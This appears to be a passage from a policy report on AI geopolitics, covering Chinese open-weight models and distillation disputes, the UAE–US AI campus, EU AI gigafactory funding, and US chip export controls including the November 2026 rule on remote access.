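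The risk to data depends on who runs the model. A copy on a ministry's own servers doesn't have to send anything to China, but a Chinese company that hosts the model holds its customers' questions. American policy partly reflects the remaining doubts. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Washington was relying on procurement bans rather than a general ban on these models.

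Use in cyberattacks is harder to document. An attacker who runs a downloaded model leaves no record with its developer, so investigators often can't tell which model was involved. The test results make misuse plausible but don't show how common it is. Closed American models can also be misused. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to break into organisations abroad. But Anthropic could see the activity and close the accounts, which Alibaba or Moonshot couldn't do for a model that someone had already downloaded.

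The sharpest dispute is about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer gets some of the stronger model's skill without paying for the research behind it. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but American developers object when a competitor distils theirs without permission.

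Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on 22 July 2026 that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, which Moonshot had unveiled six days earlier (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying*, 2026). American officials threatened investigations and sanctions. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and said that distillation was widespread in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*).

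The ministry's denial is hard to believe for the industry as a whole. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. Anthropic reported in October that it had faced industrial-scale distillation attempts, and introduced new safeguards, including limits on editing a conversation's history.

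The ministry's claim that the practice is common is better supported. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal and that developers elsewhere also use it. The public evidence about the industry is also stronger than the evidence about K3 in particular. For K3, Kratsios's post offered an official's statement. By mid-October the United States had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation.

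### The limits on supply

The new safeguards appear to be working, which is further evidence that Chinese developers relied on distillation. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but did not. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who attributed this partly to better defences against distillation. The person also said that the American rule on remote access, in force since 19 November, could delay the model until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

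Chinese developers can partly make up for a shortage of compute with better design. In late November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models three or four times its size. But foreign customers also care about the next few versions, which will be late if developers lack the compute. Those delays would not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

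The shortage of advanced chips limits Huawei's exports even more directly. Beijing wants more domestic chips for its planned data-centre network, and China's largest technology companies want more too. Every Ascend chip that Huawei exports to Malaysia or Brazil leaves one fewer for buyers in China, so for the next few years, a country that chooses a Chinese model will probably run it on American chips.

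Chinese developers may also stop giving their best models away. Schaefer says this is because rising training costs increase their need for revenue, and because more powerful models are more dangerous once anyone can download them. Xinhua's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) praises open source as a vital path to inclusive AI development, but also asks countries to "respect the independent choices of enterprises", which leaves Alibaba and Moonshot free to start charging.

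## Buying in or building at home: the United Arab Emirates and the European Union

Most countries can only choose between suppliers, but a few have enough money, energy or industry to host AI infrastructure on a large scale. The United Arab Emirates and the European Union have two of the most ambitious plans to do so. The Emirati government wants an industry that can take over from oil, and it has invested in the American AI industry to get one. The EU gets most of its cloud computing from American companies and wants to depend on them less.

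### The Abu Dhabi campus

President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The plan was for 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity on ten square miles, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). That is about thirty times the power of Huawei's Horinger site. At full size, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

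Little of the campus has been built yet. In December 2026 the developer finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, or 4% of the plan, and began commissioning them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. These 200 megawatts are part of Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) notes that the same developer is about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt data centre in the emirate of Ajman.

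The Abu Dhabi company G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, controls the company, so the campus is close to being a state project. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export business. Abu Dhabi's location helps because nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of it, close enough for a data centre there to respond quickly.

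G42 builds the campus and American companies help to run it. The 2025 terms reserve the compute for American hyperscalers (very large cloud companies) and other cloud providers with approval, so an Emirati hospital would normally use the campus as a customer of one of these providers. G42 was also to get its own chips. News agencies reported in May 2025 that draft terms would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies.

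The US government worried mainly that China would get the chips or the use of them. The Emirati government promised strict measures against diversion, and the two governments agreed to strengthen "know-your-customer" checks. These checks require a provider to find out who is really renting its machines, so that a Chinese developer can't rent them through a company registered in Dubai.

Reuters reported that the Emirates also agreed to cut their AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. G42, which had used Huawei equipment and held shares in Chinese technology companies, had already begun to cut its ties. In December 2023 Peng said that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 four months later. So the Emirates gave up their alternative supplier before they had most of the American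 chips, which left them with less bargaining power.

### What the war changed

The Gulf states used to offer investors cheap energy, plenty of capital and apparent safety. The war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began in February 2026, has made the region look less safe. In March Iranian attacks hit two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. The Emirates' alliance with the United States, which gives them access to chips, has therefore also made their data centres a target.

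Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that officials were revising the plan. After the first phase, the country would probably get a network of smaller, air-defended sites instead of one giant campus, with some sites underground and the most sensitive perhaps inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

Spreading the sites out limits what one missile can destroy, but it slows training, because chips that train a single model have to exchange results constantly and the exchanges take longer over long distances. Answering users' questions is much easier to divide among sites. A dispersed network would therefore still suit the export business that Peng describes, but it would be less attractive to a developer that wants to train its largest model there.

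The war has made Gulf data centres more expensive but has not ended American interest in them. The first buildings are complete, and Washington agreed to large chip exports to Qatar in November, after the attacks. Insurance, air defence and backup capacity will offset some of the savings from cheap energy, though nobody has published an estimate of how much.

### The European gigafactories

The EU defines an AI gigafactory as a data centre with at least three to four times as many advanced AI chips as the most powerful of its existing "AI factories", which are publicly supported supercomputing centres. The EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, opened a call for tenders on 30 July 2026. It wants up to seven gigafactories, four with at least 75,000 AI chips each and three with at least 100,000, according to *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), a summary by the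 European think tank Open Future.

The Commission hopes to raise about €30 billion for AI gigafactories, including €20 billion from private investors. According to *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), published by the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, each of the four smaller sites can receive up to €500 million of EU money and each of the three larger ones up to €1 billion. Member states have to match this EU funding of up to €5 billion, which brings the public share to as much as €10 billion.

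Governments promise to buy computing time once a site is running, which makes it easier for the owners to borrow. They won't pay for the construction directly. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes the public money as an "anchor customer". Most of that money will come from the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028 and which member states have yet to agree. Only €1 billion of EU money is firm so far.

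EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said there that Europe needed at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty as a whole, Xinhua reported. The gigafactories would account for about 6% of that. At the end of the month, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030, according to EUbusiness.

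The gigafactories alone would fall well short of the 15% target. Seven of them at the minimum size would hold 600,000 chips. If each chip is worth two and a half of Nvidia's older H100s, they would add the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, or about 9% of the world total that Stanford HAI gives. But EuroHPC JU plans to choose the winners in early 2027 and allows 18 months before they start work. If the world total only doubles by then, their share would fall below 5%, and reaching 15% would take about 5.1 million H100-equivalents. If the target counts compute by location, data centres that American companies own in Europe could fill much of the gap, but Europe could then reach 15% without becoming less dependent.

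### Power, chips and customers

Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China, according to a Commission report described in McNeil (2026), *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*. If each AI chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 2 kilowatts, a site with 100,000 chips needs 200 megawatts, the same as the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi. At €100 per megawatt-hour, its electricity would cost about €175 million a year. At American prices, a third to a half as high, it would cost roughly €90–115 million less. But a €5 billion data centre that wears out in five years loses €1 billion of value a year, so the more expensive electricity adds only about a tenth to the yearly cost. Getting a 200-megawatt grid connection soon enough may be a bigger problem than the price.

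The chips will mostly be American. The tender allows hardware from Europe or "likeminded countries", and after the EU–US trade deal the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies. European officials hope that factories in the EU will eventually make European-designed AI processors, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The first gigafactories will need chips before those processors are available.

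Finding customers may be the hardest part. The EU's purchases can cover at most 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment. If a member state only matches that, guaranteed purchases cover about a third of the cost, and the owners must sell the rest of the capacity on the market. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the tender lets American hyperscalers be large early customers, and that the EU's sovereignty conditions may not apply to the services they run there. Bidders must show how they will attract more European customers over time, but an early gigafactory could still depend for its income on the companies it was meant to replace.

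Companies have been more cautious with bids than with declarations of interest, because a declaration cost almost nothing and a winning bidder has to find billions. In June 2025 the European Commission counted 76 declarations of interest, covering 60 sites in 16 member states (*Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories*, 2025). By late October 2026 there were no bids, and the Commission moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Companies often submit large tenders at the last moment, so the lack of bids in October was weaker evidence of caution than the headline suggested.

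The deadline for the smaller sites then moved again, to 4 February 2027, because some member states needed more time to settle their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). One serious group, made up of Nokia, Telia and three other companies, has already gone public with a plan to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, as Stan reported in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026). A German group is less secure, because Vodafone and Ionos have apparently left the construction company Hochtief's planned bid, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Bericht* (2026).

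### What independence the money buys

**Chips.** Neither the Emirates nor the EU gains independence in chips. The calculation below shows roughly how much of the cost of a European-owned data centre still goes to American suppliers. The Commission estimates that a gigafactory needs at least €4–5 billion, and the calculation assumes €5 billion for 100,000 chips. Buyers and sellers rarely publish the prices they agree, so the prices used are assumptions that add up to that total.

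| Cost of one European site | Assumed amount | First recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 AI chips at €30,000 each | €3.0 billion | American chip company |
| Network equipment, other processors and software | €0.5 billion | American companies |
| Server assembly, storage and racks | €0.4 billion | European or Asian companies |
| Building, grid connection and cooling | €1.1 billion | Mostly European companies |

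American suppliers receive €3.5 billion, or 70% of the total. If nothing else changes, the American share is about 63% when the chips cost €20,000 each and 75% when they cost €40,000. The EU's grant ceilings suggest a share near the top of that range. A €1 billion grant covering 17% of the cost of computing equipment implies €5.9 billion of equipment, which would raise the American share to about 75% if the mix of equipment and the cost of the building stay the same.

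Some of this money goes on to Asia, because American chip companies pay TSMC to make the chips and mostly Korean firms for memory. If the American companies keep 70% of what they receive, they end up with about half of the original €5 billion. Five years of electricity would add about €0.9 billion to the bill and lower the share first paid to American suppliers to 59%. So the EU can keep roughly a third to two fifths of the spending at home.

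The EU does better than the UAE on ownership. European companies would own most gigafactories, keep the profits and decide whom to serve first during a shortage. G42 builds the UAE campus and can profit from it, but the agreement with Washington limits who may use the machines.

A European operator can keep a data centre running after a dispute with Washington, at least until it needs new parts or software. In Abu Dhabi, the service includes staff and systems from the American companies, which have to obey a US government order to stop. The EU's tender rules also let it restrict or exclude companies from outside the participating countries if they threaten its security, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*.

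European companies can therefore make valid claims about operation, but they sometimes claim more. Bull, a French computer maker, and Schwarz Digits, which belongs to the owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, said in November that Europe could deliver AI "entirely on its own terms" (Stan, 2026, *Bull and Schwarz Digits plan a sovereign European AI and cloud stack*). They point to servers built in France and a European cloud, but assembling the servers is part of the smallest item in the calculation above.

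**Models.** The UAE and the EU both have their own model developers. The French company Mistral runs one of the EU's largest AI data centres but hasn't kept pace with the leading American and Chinese developers, McNeil writes. An Abu Dhabi research institute publishes the open-weight Falcon models. Models are the easiest layer to protect against loss of access, since a stored copy of a good open-weight model is enough. But the EU wants gigafactories partly so that European companies can train frontier models, which takes far more compute than keeping a backup.

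A European company that runs a data centre in Europe answers mainly to European courts, while an American operator there is also subject to American data law. This is the clearest gain from the European approach, but it disappears for any capacity that an American hyperscaler rents. American export law also still applies to American chips after they are sold, so a European owner can't freely resell them or send them elsewhere. In Abu Dhabi, American law applies to both the chips and the operators, and the know-your-customer checks it requires limit which customers they can serve.

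### Insurance or costly duplication

Supporters of sovereign AI see it as protection against another order like the one to Anthropic in June. The Commission warns in its report that dependence on foreign cloud providers carries "risks to service continuity". The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of more than 3,000 European AI companies, backs the gigafactories as a way to keep European businesses from depending solely on foreign providers. The Forum's members would be among the first to benefit from the new compute.

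This insurance may cost less than the headline figures suggest, because the premium is only the extra cost of European compute over American compute. If €30 billion of data centres cost a tenth more to use than American ones would, the premium is about €3 billion over five years, or less than €1.50 a year for each EU resident. Europe might recover some of that even if nobody ever cuts off its access to American compute, because customers with a local alternative can negotiate lower prices from Amazon or Microsoft.

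Critics reply that the policy doesn't cover the most serious loss. If Washington stopped chip sales to Europe, the gigafactories would keep working but fall further behind every year, and would be largely obsolete after five. The low premium also assumes that customers fill the data centres. Each 10% of a €5 billion site that stands idle wastes about €100 million a year. The EU also expects to spread the gigafactories over at least seven member states, which helps win political support but may put some of them in places with more expensive electricity or fewer customers.

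A cheaper policy would be to reserve a moderate amount of European-run compute for hospitals, tax offices, power grids and the armed forces, keep tested open-weight models ready, and buy everything else from several foreign suppliers. This is close to the "managed interdependence" that Brookings recommends. It would protect the services whose failure would do the most harm, though it wouldn't give Europe a frontier AI company.

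The insurance argument is strong, but it justifies fewer than 600,000 chips. The case for the rest depends on whether European companies will train competitive models and find buyers for them. Open Future adds that public money for very large data centres encourages the kind of AI that needs them. The €30 billion, spread over several years, is less than 5% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to invest in 2026, so it may buy more compute than Europe needs for insurance but too little to catch up.

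The Emirates have chosen a different kind of protection, which is to give Washington reasons not to cut them off. They can't run the campus against its wishes, but they hope it will want the campus to keep running. American companies will have expensive equipment there and customers across the region, and Emirati money is helping to build data centres in the United States. This could work well while the two governments share an interest in keeping China out, but it would offer much less protection if an American administration decided that the chips should stay in the United States.

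### A deal made without them

Both the Emirates and the EU would benefit if the United States and China improved their relations, but they could lose from a particular bargain between the two. The truce over rare earths, the metals in many magnets and electronic parts, is an encouraging precedent. China announced sweeping new export controls on them in October 2025, during its trade dispute with the United States, and European manufacturers feared shortages. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, Beijing suspended the new controls for a year, and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said China had confirmed the suspension for Europe too. The EU gained from the truce, but it had no say in the terms and no promise of the same treatment next time.

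A US–China deal on chips would affect the Emirates and the EU differently. The Emirates received privileged access partly because they gave up Chinese technology. If Washington let Nvidia sell much more to China, that access would be less of an advantage, and during a shortage there might be fewer chips for Abu Dhabi. But a lasting improvement in relations could let G42 do business with Chinese companies again. The EU has less privileged access to lose, but its new data centres would compete with Chinese buyers for the same chips.

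European officials also have reason to worry about a US–China agreement on how to test powerful models. The developers of nearly all the leading models would follow the agreed standard, so the EU would find it harder to insist on different tests of its own. But if both countries applied the standard, it would also protect Europeans, who can't inspect most foreign models during development.

An agreement on AI incidents would most directly concern the countries that host the servers. A dangerous AI agent could attack a network in China from rented servers in Finland or Abu Dhabi. A call between Washington and Beijing might prevent the two governments from blaming each other, but the quickest way to stop the agent would be to call the people who can switch off those servers.

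## The fight over AI chips, from sales bans to the rule on rented computing

American export controls on AI chips have caused more open conflict between Washington and Beijing than the contest for customers abroad. The United States began by restricting sales of the best chips to China. It then restricted sales to Chinese companies in other countries, and in November 2026 it restricted the renting of chips over the internet. China has replied by restricting exports of metals that American factories need. More recently, it has discouraged its own companies from buying the chips Washington was willing to sell.

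### The first bans and the worldwide rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces American export controls. On 7 October 2022 it began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. In a notice, BIS (2023) described such chips as critical for weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance, and said it had tried not to interfere unduly with trade.

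The rule covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with each other. Nvidia slowed the connections on its best chips and kept selling them in China under new names. One of these, the H800, calculated about as fast as the H100, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 BIS changed the technical limits to catch those chips too. It also began requiring a licence to sell controlled chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg includes this rule in its summary of several measures against circumvention. Nvidia then designed the H20 to meet the new limits, giving it about a seventh of the H100's raw processing power.

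China had no chips that the United States needed, but it refined most of the world's gallium and germanium, which are used in semiconductors. In July 2023, nine months after the first American controls, it announced that it would require licenses to export both. That October, it announced the same requirement for graphite three days after the United States tightened its chip rules. In December 2024, the United States restricted exports of the fast memory that AI chips use and blacklisted about 140 companies, mostly Chinese. The next day, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

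In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide, and companies had to comply by 15 May, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Close allies were largely exempt. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, most other countries could import chips with a combined score of up to 790 million on the official measure of processing power, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, and could double this limit by giving Washington certain assurances.

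The Trump administration dropped the rule days before the compliance date. According to the risk-data company Kharon, BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and harmed relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Work on a replacement took much longer. BIS sent a draft to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

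Dropping the rule also left companies unsure which older requirements still applied. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that for a year this had allowed Chinese companies to obtain advanced chips outside China, and that nobody knew how many they had received. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) said that such sales had needed a licence all along. Data centres could keep using the chips they already had.

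### The H20, rare earths and the truce

The chip dispute became part of a trade war in April 2025. President Trump raised tariffs steeply, and China's response included export licensing for seven rare earths. That month the US government also told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. This in practice stopped the sales, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion.

Three months later the government said it would grant the licences after all. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 ban "a negotiating chip" that Washington had used in trade talks with China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology and that it wasn't selling them even its third-best product. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

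By then Beijing no longer wanted its companies to buy the chip. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including "backdoors", which Nvidia denied. Officials then urged companies to avoid the chip. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remarks had insulted senior Chinese leaders and contributed to the decision. Beijing also had a commercial reason, since every company that gave up the H20 became a possible customer for Huawei.

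In late September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. This "affiliates rule" was meant to stop firms such as Huawei from obtaining restricted technology through subsidiaries, according to Transport Topics' *US Pauses Crackdown on Blacklisted Chinese Firms*. Ten days later, China followed with sweeping controls on rare earths. These copied the American method, because they would have applied to goods that foreign companies made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material. They singled out uses in advanced chipmaking for case-by-case review.

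Trump and Xi agreed on a truce at the end of October. The United States suspended the affiliates rule until 9 November 2026. China suspended its new controls and agreed to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. This effectively removed some restrictions dating from 2023. China's countermeasures to the chip controls therefore won it a concession on the affiliates rule, but the chip controls stayed in place.

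### The H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 has nearly seven times the processing power of the H20, and the 2023 rules had kept it out of China.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law in January. BIS would review applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The chips had to be tested in an American laboratory, and applicants had to list remote users. Testing in the United States also let the government collect its 25% as an import tariff.

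Few Chinese orders followed. The press reported in January that Chinese customs officers were turning H200s away, and later that Beijing would let some large companies import them under conditions. In late February Nvidia told investors that it had not yet earned any revenue from the H200 in China and didn't know whether China would allow imports. This was the second chip in a row whose sales Beijing had limited after Washington relaxed a restriction.

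### What the November 2026 rule requires

Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's newest chips, and they could legally use them abroad. BIS had concluded in advisory opinions in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore give a Chinese developer remote access to chips that required a licence to ship to China, as the law firm Wiley Rein explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

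The new rule narrows that gap. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to a company headquartered in China. A company with a Chinese ultimate parent counts as Chinese wherever it is registered. The rule also covers Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo. The government reviews applications case by case, so it can approve some of them.

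"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Data centres that work as a single system count together.

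This is a low limit for a company that wants to train a leading model today, but it still allows substantial training. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.8 million hours of chip time on its H800s. The same training would take about five months on 760 chips of that speed. A company could also rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres. Like the Emirates' plan for dispersed sites, this arrangement would suit serving users better than training models.

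The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that online shops and social media companies show their users. BIS considers these systems less dangerous, but the same chips can train a language model, and a data centre can't easily see what a customer is computing.

The rule also has a separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which exempts companies headquartered in the United States. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to this list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Commerce Department threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

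In 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, which American rules had barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. A less noticed part of the new rule makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made by factories abroad.

The rule's text makes it effective on publication, which was 19 November 2026. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a 90-day delay, but that applies only to data centres that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies. They must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". The rule is an interim final rule, so it is in force while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027, and BIS may still revise it.

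### Who wrote it

BIS published the rule, but said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release (BIS, 2026). Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The Treasury's role is notable because its secretary, Bessent, has led the trade negotiations with China, but it doesn't prove that the administration meant the rule as a bargaining tool.

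A scandal at Nvidia is another possible explanation for the timing. Jensen Huang had resigned as the company's chief executive on 12 November, after acknowledging a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that Nvidia supplies. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may have hastened publication, but it can't explain why the rule exists. Lawyers had long expected a rule on remote access, and amendments to ten parts of the export regulations take more than four days to draft. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*.

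### A data centre in Singapore

Suppose a Singaporean company owns a data centre with 10,000 H100s and rents 8,000 of them to the local subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer. Before the rule, the owner could import the chips without a licence because Singapore was not a restricted destination and the owner was not Chinese. The developer's engineers in Hangzhou could then train a model on them over the internet. The exporter might have needed a licence if it knew the work was for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

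The tenant's 8,000 chips have a combined TPP of about 126 million, more than ten times the new limit. The owner therefore has until 17 February to get a licence. Without one, it can either keep the tenant and risk losing access to future chips or cut the tenant's share to about 760 chips. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the other 7,240 chips bring in about $127 million a year. While compute is scarce, the owner can probably rent them to another customer. The tenant will find it harder to replace them, because data centres in every other country face the same rule.

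Even if the Chinese tenant leaves, the owner will need a licence for its next shipment of chips, because Singapore is on the list of five. The table shows when an exporter needs a licence, assuming a Chinese tenant is above the limit and isn't running a recommender system.

| Owner of the data centre | Main tenant | Licence for new chips before the rule | Licence for new chips now |
|---|---|---|---|
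| Singaporean | Singaporean | No | Yes, because of the location |
| Singaporean | Chinese | No | Yes, because of the location and the tenant |
| American | Singaporean | No | No, if the exporter meets the reporting rules |
| American | Chinese | No | Yes, because of the tenant |
| Chinese | Anyone | Yes | Yes |

The owner may also worry about earlier remote-access arrangements, because the rule contains assertions about their legal status that Morrison Foerster calls "contestable". Singapore's government was reviewing the rule the day after its release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

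### What the controls have done

The clearest effect is China's shortage of compute. It has only about a tenth of the world's supply, despite having spare data-centre space. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. But Beijing caused part of the recent shortfall itself by discouraging purchases of the H20 and H200.

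Smuggling has weakened the controls but not defeated them. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is far larger than anything prosecutors have documented. On the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, less than 1% of Epoch AI's estimate. Either the authorities catch very little of the smuggling or the estimate is too high, and its range is wide enough that both could be partly true.

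Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he testified that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. Huang also said that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing*.

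Chinese chips have improved, but they remain well behind Nvidia's. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its Ascend 950, planned for 2026, would perform about one quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. Nvidia's H200, which went on sale in 2024, performs about two quadrillion. Huawei partly makes up for this by linking thousands of chips into one system. This uses more electricity, but China has plenty. China has more trouble making enough chips, because the Netherlands has never allowed ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, to ship them there. Chinese factories use older machines, which produce fewer good chips from each silicon wafer.

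### Are the controls worth the conflict?

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, which focuses on competition with China, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the new rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". The reasoning is that developers need compute to train models, test new ideas and serve customers, so a country with a tenth of the supply has to do less of each. The recent delays at Z.AI and Moonshot fit this reasoning well.

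The United States has a large lead over China in compute but only a small lead in models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in July 2026, after nearly four years of export controls on chips. Supporters of the controls can reasonably answer that Chinese developers got there partly by renting American chips and distilling American models, and that both are now harder. If Chinese models fall clearly behind in 2027, the controls will deserve some of the credit, though it will be hard to separate the effect of the rule on rented computing from that of the new safeguards against distillation.

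Nvidia has long argued that the controls help China become self-reliant. When Chinese companies can't buy American chips, they buy Huawei's, which funds better chips and leads developers to write software for them. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. The argument gained further support after the November rule, when large Chinese companies shifted their Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers.

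Defenders of the controls reply that China was pursuing self-reliance anyway. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first ban. Beijing later held back purchases of the H20 and H200 even when Washington allowed the sales, which supports their argument. China might have been a more willing customer if the United States had never cut it off, but selling chips now won't restore its trust. Extra demand also helps Huawei only if its suppliers can make more chips, and they can't do so quickly without the chipmaking machines that the controls restrict.

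Another argument for the controls is that the United States can trade them away. The best evidence is the 2025 truce, in which Washington suspended the affiliates rule and American factories got their rare earths. The November rule would also be easy to trade because licences are reviewed case by case, so the government could approve more of them for Chinese tenants without changing the law.

This argument conflicts with the first one. Moolenaar said the most advanced American chips were "simply not for sale", but a government can't get anything in return for a restriction it will never lift. If it does lift the restriction, other countries will wonder whether security was the real reason for it, and Singapore may be less willing to police a rule that Washington could bargain away next month. Each side also learns that new restrictions are worth having before a negotiation. China's rare-earth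 controls of October 2025 fit that logic at least as well as anything the United States did.

### Beijing's reply to the new rule

On 17 November, the day after the rule's release, China's Ministry of Commerce warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The rule was not yet in force and a summit between the two governments was days away, so Beijing could issue the warning and wait before acting.

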